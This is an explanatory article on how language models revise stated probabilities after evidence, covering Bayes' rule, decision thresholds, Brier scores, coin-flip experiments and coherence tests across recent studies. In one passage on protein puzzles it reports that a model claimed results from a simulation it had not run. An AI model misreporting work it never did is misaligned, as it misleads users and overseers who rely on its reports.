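# How language models revise stated probabilities after new evidence

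## Stated probabilities, Bayes' rule and decision thresholds

A large language model is a program that continues a text one fragment, or token, at a time. People ask these models for probabilities, such as the chance that a patient will get worse, that a piece of code will fail its tests, or that a bill will pass by the end of the year. The number the model gives is its stated probability. If the user then adds a laboratory result or a news report and asks again, the number usually changes. Researchers have run experiments, most of them in 2025 and 2026, to measure how much it changes, in which direction, and whether the change is correct.

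Judging how a model should have revised its probability takes some care. Bayes' rule gives an exact answer once someone has specified how reliable the evidence is, but in most practical cases nobody has. The stated probability is also less dependable than it looks, because a different method of eliciting it from the same model may well give a different value.

### Three ways to get a probability

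The obvious way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one, typically by prompting it for an answer and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is correct. A researcher can also use token probabilities instead of the probability the model states. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software with access to these values can look up the probability of "Yes" or average the probabilities of the words in a longer answer. Repeated sampling doesn't require this access. The researcher sends the same prompt many times with random sampling turned on, then counts how often the answers agree or averages the numbers the model gives.

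Token probabilities and stated probabilities can disagree because they measure different things. A token probability is the likelihood of one string of words at one point in one text, so it depends on phrasing as well as content. If a correct answer has three accepted spellings, its probability is split among them. A stated probability is itself generated text and need not match the distribution behind the answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of five models, mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above the share of correct answers. A gap of 60 points is possible only if a model gets at most 40% right, so these are weak models on hard questions, and the figures provide little evidence about stronger ones.

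Earlier studies disagreed on whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026) offer a reason in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Using five open models and four question-answering datasets, they held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token score for the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. This changed the difference between the two methods in expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) by 0.287, about as much as the difference itself (0.304). The better method changed in 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset. Token probabilities are therefore not a neutral standard for checking a model's stated confidence.

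Stated probabilities are also flawed because they cluster on a few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes asking the model for a number and also reading the probabilities of its digit tokens. When a model writes "95", the 9 and the 5 each come from a distribution over possible digits, and averaging over those distributions gives a continuous estimate instead of a round number.

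Most experiments on revision ask the model to state its probability, and there is a decent case for doing so. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then tested how well a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the others. For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. On this account, a stated probability is a noisy measurement of the hidden number, and part of the noise comes from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.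 In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined for this, about half of the variation between repeated answers to the same case came from differences in the sampled reasoning.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability of a claim before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them most simply through odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. The rule is then a single multiplication, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) lists as the Odds Ratio Rule:

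posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For a positive medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, called its weight of evidence, whatever the prior.

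Suppose a piece of code has a 0.20 probability of failing, and an automatic check is right 80% of the time, both for code that fails and for code that works. A warning is four times as likely for code that fails as for code that works (0.8 against 0.2), so it raises the odds of failure from 0.25 to 1 and the probability from 0.20 to 0.50. An all-clear has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, so it lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.0625 and the probability from 0.20 to about 0.059.

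Both results carry the same weight. The log-odds start at −1.39; the warning adds 1.39 and the all-clear takes 1.39 away. Yet the probability rises by 30 points in one case and falls by 14 in the other. The same check applied to other priors gives other pairs of movements:

| Prior | After a warning | After an all-clear | Movement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.174 | 0.013 | +12 / −4 |
| 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.059 | +30 / −14 |
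| 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.200 | +30 / −30 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.500 | +14 / −30 |

The cause is headroom, the distance from the current probability to 1 for upward movements or to 0 for downward ones. At 0.20, there are 80 points above and only 20 below. If the cases started out improbable, finding that warnings move a model's probabilities twice as far as all-clears does not yet show a bias. Dividing each movement by its headroom does not solve the problem. In the example, the warning uses 38% of the available headroom and the all-clear uses 71%, which would suggest the opposite bias in a reviewer that follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

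Counting cases also shows that the movements must differ. Out of 100 pieces of code, 20 are bad and produce 16 warnings, while 80 are good and produce another 16, for a total of 32 warnings and 68 all-clears. The posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, must average to the prior: 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.059 = 0.20. The rarer result therefore has to move the probability further. This averaging property is an instance of the law of iterated expectation, which *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adapts into a test of whether a model's reported probabilities are consistent with one another.

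A warning and an all-clear carry equal weight only when the check's two error rates are equal. A check that catches 95% of bad code but also flags 40% of good code has a likelihood ratio of 2.4 for a warning and one twelfth for an all-clear. The all-clear therefore shifts the log-odds nearly three times as far as the warning, and a reviewer would be right to give it more weight.

### From a probability to an action

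A probability does not by itself settle what to do. Let p be the probability that a piece of code, a patch, will fail. Let C_FA be the cost of a false acceptance (approving a patch that fails) and C_FR the cost of a false rejection (refusing one that works), with correct decisions costing nothing. Accepting then has an expected cost of p × C_FA, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FR. Rejection is at least as cheap when

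p × C_FA ≥ (1 − p) × C_FR, that is, when p ≥ C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.50. If a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection, it is 1/11, or about 0.091. Smolin and Wilder point out that the threshold can be framed in three ways that lead to the same choices for someone who only cares about expected value. It can be stated directly as 1/(r + 1), as a bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses one if it does not, or as a rule that makes a missed event r times as bad as a false alarm.

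Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, illustrate the separate roles of probability and cost with a patch that has a 20% chance of failing. If wrongly accepting a patch costs as much as wrongly rejecting one, accepting it costs 0.20 on average and rejecting it 0.80, so the reviewer should accept. If wrongly accepting costs ten times as much, accepting costs 2.0 on average and rejecting still costs 0.80, so the reviewer should reject, even though the patch's chance of failing has not changed. Evidence can also change the action by changing the probability. After an all-clear, the patch from the earlier example has a 0.059 chance of failing, which is below even the strict threshold, so the reviewer should accept it under both policies.

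If a model adjusts its probability to reflect how serious each error is, it counts that seriousness twice, because the decision threshold already includes it. Suppose a patch has a 0.05 chance of failing. Under the ten-to-one rule, a reviewer should accept it, since the expected loss is 0.50 for accepting and 0.95 for rejecting. A reviewer that raises its estimate to 0.12 because mistakes are serious, and then applies the lowered threshold, will reject the patch. Lowering an estimate from 0.20 to 0.08 causes the opposite error, and the reviewer accepts a patch it should reject under the same rule. The adjusted probability is also hard to reuse, because a team that weighs the errors differently can't tell how much of the number describes the patch.

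High stakes are sometimes evidence, since a hospital that describes missed cases as catastrophic may see sicker patients. An experiment can control for this by stating the base rate outright and keeping it the same under every cost policy, as Kudum and colleagues did. Any remaining change in the stated probability when only the cost policy changes is called policy dependence.

### Calibration and the Brier score

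A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. For example, about 20% of the events given a probability of 0.20 should happen. Poor calibration is different from policy dependence. Probabilities that are always ten percentage points too high are badly calibrated, but they mean the same thing from one prompt to the next, so subtracting ten points can correct them.

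Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell cases apart. If 2 out of 10 patches fail, a forecaster who gives every patch a 0.20 probability of failure is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good patch from a bad one. The Brier score rewards this ability as well as calibration. It is the mean squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.50 scores 0.25. The first forecaster scores (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.16. A second forecaster, who says 0.60 for the two patches that fail and 0.10 for the eight that work, scores much better, at (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.04. Its calibration on these ten patches is worse, because every patch it rated at 0.60 failed and none it rated at 0.10 did.

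Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists common mistakes, including believing that a low score proves good calibration and comparing scores between populations. A forecaster who knows that the true risk is 0.10 can expect a score of 0.09, and one who knows that it is 0.50 can expect 0.25, though neither could do any better. The score is useful because it is strictly proper, meaning that forecasting the true probability always gives the best expected score. Missing the true probability by ε adds only ε² to the expected score, so a needless shift of ten percentage points away from it adds 0.01. Small differences in Brier score can therefore accompany quite large changes in individual probabilities.

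### Four yardsticks for a revision

An experimenter needs a standard for how much a model's stated probability should change before judging that the model over-reacted or under-reacted. The published experiments use four such standards, each suited to a different question.

The strictest test gives the model a likelihood ratio. The prompt states how reliable the check is, so the experimenter can calculate the correct posterior with Bayes' rule and measure the model's error in each case without waiting for an outcome. The calculation assumes that the check's mistakes are unrelated to the evidence the model has already considered. If the same misleading comment in the code caused both the model and the check to err, a warning should shift the odds by less than the stated factor of four. The test also measures only how well the model uses a stated reliability. A doctor who pastes in a laboratory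 result without stating its reliability needs the model to judge the strength of the evidence too, and a good score on this test doesn't show that it can.

When no likelihood ratio is given, researchers can use the model's own. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs such as Shakespeare and Jane Austen as a speaker's favourite author. The expected update is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model gives the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" after each author's name. The observed update is the change in the log-odds between the two names when the sentence comes first. The main measure is the correlation between expected and observed updates. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1, but its under-reaction would show in the slope of the line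 relating observed to expected updates.

A model's updates can be consistent with its own likelihoods and still be wrong. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* that some ways of having a model take in evidence gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others followed a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the task. They attribute this to inaccuracies in the models' probabilistic picture of the world, which exact reasoning carries into its conclusions.

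Scoring forecasts against real outcomes avoids this problem. With enough resolved cases, comparing Brier scores before and after the evidence shows whether the revisions brought the forecasts closer to the truth. A single case shows almost nothing, because an event with a probability of 0.50 fails to happen half the time. Even in a large sample, the score reflects the accuracy of the final probability and is a poor measure of whether the revision was the right size for the evidence. If a model starts far too low, an increase much too large for the evidence may still improve its score.

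Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, reject final outcomes as the reference for another reason. They argue that scoring against the outcome expects a model to foresee it and penalises honest uncertainty. This is true of a single question but less persuasive over many, since a strictly proper score favours honest uncertainty on average. They instead use changes in the combined human forecast on the prediction site Metaculus as news comes in. They assembled 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, using only questions with at least 100 individual forecasts. This provides a reference for how large a revision should be when the news arrives, even for evidence whose strength nobody could quantify.

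The comparison is weak because the crowd and the model see different information. Yuan and colleagues located news by watching for new comments on a question, searching for articles from the preceding week and keeping the one that best matched the comment. The model received a short excerpt from that article, while the forecasters could read anything online and some may have revised their forecasts before the comment appeared. They acknowledge that they cannot reproduce what the forecasters knew. A crowd can also be slow to respond to news, and a model that matches a slow crowd is slow too.

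### What could explain a departure

Suppose a group of models in an experiment raises its probabilities too much after warnings. A bias towards alarm could explain this, but several more mundane explanations are worth considering first.

Some of the change in a stated probability is random variation between calls. When Kudum and colleagues sent unchanged prompts to four code-review systems a second time, the numbers differed by 0.046 to 0.154 on average, depending on the system. Random variation tends to cancel in an average of signed changes, but it inflates an average of absolute changes, which cannot be negative. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models the same questions five times and found that answers varied most near 0.5 and less towards 0 and 1. In the worked example, the probability is therefore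 likely to vary more after the warning, which puts it near 0.5, than after the all-clear. Repeating the unchanged prompt gives a baseline to subtract from the change measured after new evidence.

When most starting probabilities lie on one side of 0.5, they have more room to move in one direction than the other, which explains unequal movements in percentage points. Converting the probabilities to log-odds corrects for this, as does using a mirrored set of cases. If the asymmetry reverses when the prior changes from 0.20 to 0.80, the difference in room caused it, whereas a real tendency to overweight warnings would persist.

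A wrong prior is harder to spot. Suppose the experimenter assumes a prior of 0.20, but the model's own prior is 0.40. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 4 correctly takes the model to 0.73, and an all-clear correctly takes it to 0.14. The experimenter expects 0.50 and 0.059, so the model appears to over-react to the warning and under-react to the all-clear, as an alarmist would, even though both revisions were the right size. Asking for a probability before showing the evidence distinguishes a wrong prior from biased revision, provided the experimenter measures each revision from the model's own starting point.

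A shared bias is an error in the same direction across different models that remains after these checks. Zhu and Griffiths found an example when they had four models judge related events, such as "A", "B but not A" and "A or B", where the first two probabilities must add up to the third. The sums failed in a similar pattern in all four models, and they attribute this to a pull of every judgment towards a prior centred on 0.5. Such a pull also affects revisions. If each report is 0.8 times the correct value plus 0.1, the reported probability rises from 0.26 to 0.50 after a warning and falls from 0.26 to 0.147 after an all-clear. In log-odds, those steps are 1.05 and 0.71 when both should be 1.39, so a symmetrical reporting habit looks like reluctance to accept good news. Pooling results across models can mislead in the opposite direction, because strong but opposite tendencies can average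 to near zero. Kudum and colleagues found such opposite tendencies in responses to warnings and all-clears, and no common warning bias.

The model may also have reacted to the cost policy. When the error costs appear in the same prompt as the evidence, researchers can separate the two effects only by also running the same cases with a different policy and everything else fixed.

Finally, the form of the question can by itself change stated probabilities considerably. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence in a supplied answer changed with how a correct answer was written. Near the ends of the scale, rounding alone can distort the measured revision. A model that gives only multiples of 0.05 cannot report 0.059 after an all-clear. If it gives 0.05, the step in log-odds is 1.56 and the model seems to over-react; if it gives 0.10, the step is 0.81 and it seems to under-react. Asking for the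 same judgment on a finer scale would show whether the model or the answer format was responsible.

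## Coin flips and tests of consistency with Bayes' rule

A coin of unknown bias is the simplest case in which an experimenter can work out the correct revision exactly. Each flip is evidence about the coin's fixed chance of landing heads. If someone starts with a uniform prior, which treats every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then sees k heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that the next flip lands heads. After three heads in four flips, that probability is 4/6, or about 0.67. The task needs no medical or political knowledge, so ignorance of the subject can't explain a wrong answer.

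### Flips outweigh instructions

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small open models with at most 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave each model an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and read the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails", rather than asking the model to state a probability. They then rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. Across 50 wordings of the sentence, every model favoured heads before the prompt included any flip results, some of them strongly.

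When the prompt said that the coin lands on heads X% of the time, models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever X was. Instruction-tuned models did a little better, mostly when X was 0 or 100. Example flips in the prompt had much more effect than the stated percentage. Three flips brought the probabilities noticeably closer to the coin's true rate, although even 100 did not close the gap completely. Size did not help in one family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, where the largest was mostly further from the true rate than the smaller ones.

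To see how the models weighed old flips against new ones, Gupta and colleagues switched coins halfway through a series of 100 flips, from one with a 0.75 chance of heads to one with a 0.25 chance. They compared each model's probabilities with those from a simple updating rule that keeps running counts of heads and tails. Before each new flip, the rule multiplies both counts by a discount factor, γ, and after the flip it adds 1 to the count for whichever side came up. The estimate is the heads count divided by the total. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin that never changes. With a smaller γ, older flips count for less and the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the estimate rests on the equivalent of at most that many flips.

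| Model | Best-fitting γ | Most flips the estimate can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from bad priors. The curves support this, since the estimates rise and fall when they should. But the discount they call slight is not slight for most of these models. Five of the eight fitted values limit the estimate to about three flips' worth of evidence or less, which is a serious fault when judging a coin whose bias doesn't change. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning shortens the models' memory,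 which is true for two of the three pairs in the table but not for Mistral.

The discount may be partly reasonable, because the coin's bias did change and an observer who suspected a change would be right to give recent flips more weight. Ordinary updating with γ = 1 is the correct standard only for an observer who is sure that the bias stays the same, so the experiment can't distinguish a short memory from a reasonable allowance for change.

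### Equal estimates that rest on unequal evidence

A single estimate doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose one person has seen 4 heads in 8 flips and another has seen 40 heads in 80. With a uniform prior, both should estimate the probability of heads at 0.50. Both then see 16 new flips, 12 of them heads. The first person's estimate should move to (4 + 12 + 1)/(8 + 16 + 2) = 17/26, or 0.65, and the second's to (40 + 12 + 1)/(80 + 16 + 2) = 53/98, or 0.54.

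Evidence with a fixed likelihood ratio adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prior. These flips don't have a fixed likelihood ratio, so the same 16 flips can add 0.64 to the log-odds of heads in one case and 0.16 in the other without breaking that rule. They are evidence about the coin's rate of heads, and they affect the probability of heads on the next flip only through that rate. After 8 flips, many rates remain plausible (the standard deviation is 0.15), so a run of heads can shift the estimate a long way. After 80 flips, the standard deviation is 0.055, so the same run shifts the estimate much less.

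In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' estimates reflect this difference. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 8 to 64 earlier flips. Some prompts contained every flip as a string of heads and tails, while others contained a one-sentence summary with the numbers of heads, tails and total flips. Both formats give the same evidence, so they should lead to the same belief. The researchers then added new flips, usually 16, with either 25% or 75% heads, and asked for an estimate.

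The researchers used the answers to calculate how many flips the old estimate was worth to the model. If the share of heads in the old evidence influences the final answer twice as much as the share in 16 new flips, the old evidence counts as 32 flips, and the model scores 32. An ideal observer who has seen 64 flips scores 64, however those flips were presented. Because the score is based on a ratio, it doesn't penalize a model for pulling all its probabilities towards 0.5.

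The nine models gave 64 flips the weight of 20 to 53 flips when shown a record of them and 9 to 151 when shown a summary, so they did not err in a consistent direction. Part of the spread came from which question was asked. Li and colleagues asked some models for both the expected number of heads in the next 100 flips and the probability that the next flip would be heads. For an ideal observer, the first answer divided by 100 equals the second. The four models below show how much the result depended on the form of the evidence and on the question.

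| Model | Record, expected count | Summary, expected count | Record, next flip | Summary, next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

A simpler comparison gave the same result. In six models that they ran on their own machines, Li and colleagues picked out records and summaries of 64 flips that had produced estimates within 0.02 of each other, and added the same 16 flips to both. In five of the six models, the estimates then moved by clearly different amounts. The estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one from the record in four models, and the estimate from the record moved 2.5 times as far in the fifth. The 16 new flips also shifted the estimate about twice as far when given as a count as when written out.

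The proposed explanation is that these models keep no running count of evidence. For each question, the model re-reads the text and relies on whatever sense of quantity the text conveys. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The same 64 flips then counted as 58 to 67 flips, whether presented as a record or a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the miscount, which is good evidence that the written total drove the answer.

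A second test of the explanation gave less consistent results. Li and colleagues altered the internal activations of three models to mimic the effect of having read a long run of heads or tails. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the inserted belief mostly vanished after 16 new flips, as expected for a belief with no supporting evidence in the text. In Qwen3.8-27B, it lasted about as well as a belief from real flips. Li and colleagues had also fixed a set of predictions before testing the larger models. The predictions about what determines a belief's worth held in five of six cases, but the predictions about the exact form of the dependence held in only three of eight.

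Current commercial models do better, though not uniformly. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated 64 flips as worth about 64, whether they were given a summary or the full record. Claude Opus 5.5 did so with a reasoning step that users can't switch off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the corresponding record. This matters in practice because long-running assistants often replace old material with a summary to save space. A summary can preserve the current estimate and still change how the model responds to the next piece of evidence. The error can go in either direction, so no constant correction will remove it.

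The same experiments help to explain why the models tested by Gupta and colleagues ignored what the prompt said about the coin. Gupta and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, which a stated rate barely affects in small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the share of heads in a written record by 10 points changed the next-word probability by about 7 points, while the same change in a rate reported by a source changed it by about 0.1. When the small models were asked for an estimate instead, statements had a large effect and records a small one, so the finding that flips outweigh instructions depends partly on the method of measurement.

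The short memories also look less general. With a γ of 0.47, the value fitted to the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, earlier flips would have almost no influence after 16 new ones. Li and colleagues found that in the chat version of that model, a record of 64 flips still carried as much weight as 17 flips by the next-word measure. Their prompts made clear that the new flips came from the same coin, which may partly explain the difference.

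### Do a model's own probabilities fit together?

Nobody knows the true likelihoods outside coin flips and similar puzzles, but researchers can still test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another.

One such test checks whether a model's possible posteriors average to its prior, as Bayes' rule requires. For the person who has seen 4 heads in 8 flips and says 0.50, one more head would move the estimate to 6/11 and one more tail to 5/11, which average to 0.50. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate this property in controlled experiments with coin-like and bell-curve data. That finding fits poorly with the conclusion that models update in a broadly Bayesian way.

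Discounting earlier flips can't cause that violation. Under the discounting rule fitted by Gupta and colleagues, if the current estimate is p and the running total is N, the expected heads count after the next flip is γpN + p, and the new total is γN + 1. The first is p times the second, so the estimates still average to p. The rule passes the averaging test even though it discards most of the evidence and its estimate depends on the order of the flips. Passing this test is necessary but far from sufficient for Bayesian updating about a fixed coin.

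Another approach is to check whether a model's probabilities allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that the model would accept at those probabilities but that together guarantee it a loss. If someone gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, a bookmaker can sell them a ticket on each for a total of 1.10, and exactly one ticket will pay out 1. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for such contradictions in three models' answers to questions about future events. They checked whether the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives added up to 1, whether a broader event was at least as probable as a narrower one inside it, and whether two descriptions of the same event received the same probability. When they asked the related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers were contradictory for almost every combination of model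 and rule. When they asked them in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

The result depends heavily on whether the model can see its earlier answers. A model that sees them can make its next number consistent with them, which shows that it can apply the rules of probability but not that it would give the same numbers in a new conversation. Asking in separate conversations is a harder test, and probably a more relevant one for someone who consults a model about the same case on different days.

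The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is a test of the harder kind. Imran and colleagues calculated it as the correlation between the updates implied by a model's own likelihoods and the updates the model made. They obtained the prior, the likelihood and the posterior from separate runs, so that no run included another's output. In each run, they gave the model a text and added up the log probabilities of the tokens that spelled out the claim or the evidence. Their data had ten categories, each with at least five claims, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories to put before the text, for a total of 6,460 comparisons.

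The tests covered five families of pre-trained models without instruction tuning, with up to about 14 billion parameters. Every coefficient was positive. Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the parameter count.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope of observed on expected | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
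| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 76% |

The models look worse by their slopes than by their coefficients. A perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1, and all of these models have slopes below 0.5. With a slope of 0.48, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move an even-odds claim to a probability of about 0.66, when it should reach 0.80. Even the best model in the table moved in the wrong direction in about a quarter of the comparisons, judged by its own stated probabilities.

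Imran and colleagues describe the low slopes as under-updating and leave the cause open, noting that the slope was lower when the evidence sentences were less probable. Measurement error is a plausible contributor. The expected update, plotted on the horizontal axis, is the difference between a whole sentence's log probabilities in two contexts, and incidental wording choices affect both. Random error in the expected update flattens the fitted line even if the true slope is 1. The low slopes are therefore weak evidence that the models update too little.

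The link between model size and consistency also depends on the measure. Earlier work by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no gain in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues contrast this with their own result and suggest that the earlier work measured the size of the errors and so penalised a model for making bolder predictions, which a correlation doesn't do. The trend would need to be tested on today's models before being extended to them, since the largest model here is small by current standards and instruction tuning can change token probabilities considerably.

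*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to models playing games and finds that their beliefs become less coherent as a game goes on. This was true of both the beliefs the models stated and those decoded from their internal activations. In early rounds, the decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones.

Models that can reason before answering now do much of the arithmetic correctly. Filbry and colleagues invented fictional families of proteins, put all the relevant probabilities in the prompt, and let the models choose experiments and update on the results. Without reasoning, all five models tested soon drifted from the correct posterior, and by the end they gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian agent did. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it computed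 the posterior almost exactly, with occasional calculation errors. When the problem had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but reported results from one it had not run. This failure largely disappeared when the model could calculate the update in code.

### When exact updating gives a worse answer

Those protein puzzles give the model the correct likelihoods, but a model asked about a patient or a court case has to estimate them itself. Following Bayes' rule exactly is then not always best.

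Chen and colleagues measured how far an update departs from Bayes' rule with a quantity they call the information processing gap. The idea goes back to the statistician Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 treated any updating method as a way of turning a prior and a likelihood into a posterior. Zellner showed that, on a particular measure of information, Bayes' rule loses none. For any other method, the loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior it produces and the Bayesian one. This divergence is an average log ratio between two sets of probabilities, and it is zero only when they match. If the prior and likelihood imply a probability of 0.50 and the model's stated probability is 0.60, the loss is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02.

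In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the model itself supplied the prior and the likelihoods, for four fixed hypotheses at a time. A gap of zero therefore means only that the model's posterior agrees with its other answers. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) makes the same point about Zellner's measure in general. The loss measures coherence with the prior and likelihood and is unrelated to closeness to the truth.

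This is why updates that followed a learned rule of thumb could often beat exact Bayesian ones on the task. Suppose a check on a piece of code has a likelihood ratio of 4, but a model treats it as 20. If the initial probability of failure is 0.20, the correct updated probability is 0.50. Exact updating with the model's ratio multiplies the initial odds of 0.25 by 20, which gives a probability of 0.83. A rule of thumb that moves only half as far in log-odds gives 0.53, which is inconsistent with the model's own assumption but nearly correct. Compared with the correct answer, the exact update adds 0.11 to the expected Brier score, and the rule of thumb adds less than 0.001.

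Wrong assumptions about independence have the same effect. Three news stories that all repeat one press release provide only as much evidence as a single report. If that report has a likelihood ratio of 4, it should raise the probability of a claim from 0.20 to 0.50. A reasoner who treats the stories as independent will multiply the odds by 64 and end at 0.94. Someone who vaguely feels that repeated stories shouldn't count for much will end closer to 0.50, even though they couldn't write down a likelihood for any of the stories.

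Chen and colleagues attribute the disadvantage of exact updating to the models' picture of the world, but noise in the models' answers could also explain it. A model rarely has to state how probable some evidence would be if a hypothesis were false, so its answers may be noisy, and exact updating carries that noise into the posterior. Asking for the posterior directly avoids this question, so it could do better even if what the model has learned about the subject is sound. Telling the two explanations apart would require repeating the likelihood questions and averaging the answers. If exact updating then no longer did worse, noise would be the explanation.

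Departing from Bayes' rule can also make a model's answers worse. Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions about animals, again taking the likelihoods from the models' own answers, and exact updating beat the direct answers of every model without reasoning. The difference may be due to the subject, because models know very well whether a given animal swims. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) found large departures from Bayes' rule that often left models' probabilities worse after the evidence than before it.

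Confidence and accuracy can also diverge when evidence varies in reliability. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o quiz questions with passages of different quality and recorded the models' answers and stated confidence. The results below are for GPT-4o on 200 science questions.

| Passage supplied with the question | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
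| None | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Correct explanation | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Correct explanation plus sentences contradicting it | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Right answer reached by guesswork or vague memory | 0.902 | 0.880 |
| Explanation belonging to a different question | 0.861 | 0.700 |
| Explanation with every sentence replaced by a false one | 0.875 | 0.675 |

Confidence rose when a good explanation was available, as it should. An explanation for a different question lowered confidence by six points, though it was irrelevant and should have had no effect. When the passage contained a lucky guess, accuracy rose by 15 points while confidence dropped slightly. The clearest failure came from GPT-3.5 on arithmetic problems, where false explanations raised its confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

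Kim and colleagues also wrote pairs of passages that both contained the correct answer but differed in how trustworthy they looked, such as one from an authoritative source and one from an anonymous post. The more trustworthy-looking passage raised stated confidence. It also raised accuracy when the pair contrasted recent findings with old ones, or an experiment with an eyewitness account. When the pair differed in the source's reputation or the amount of detail, the less trustworthy-looking passage led to higher accuracy in the tests that used stated confidence.

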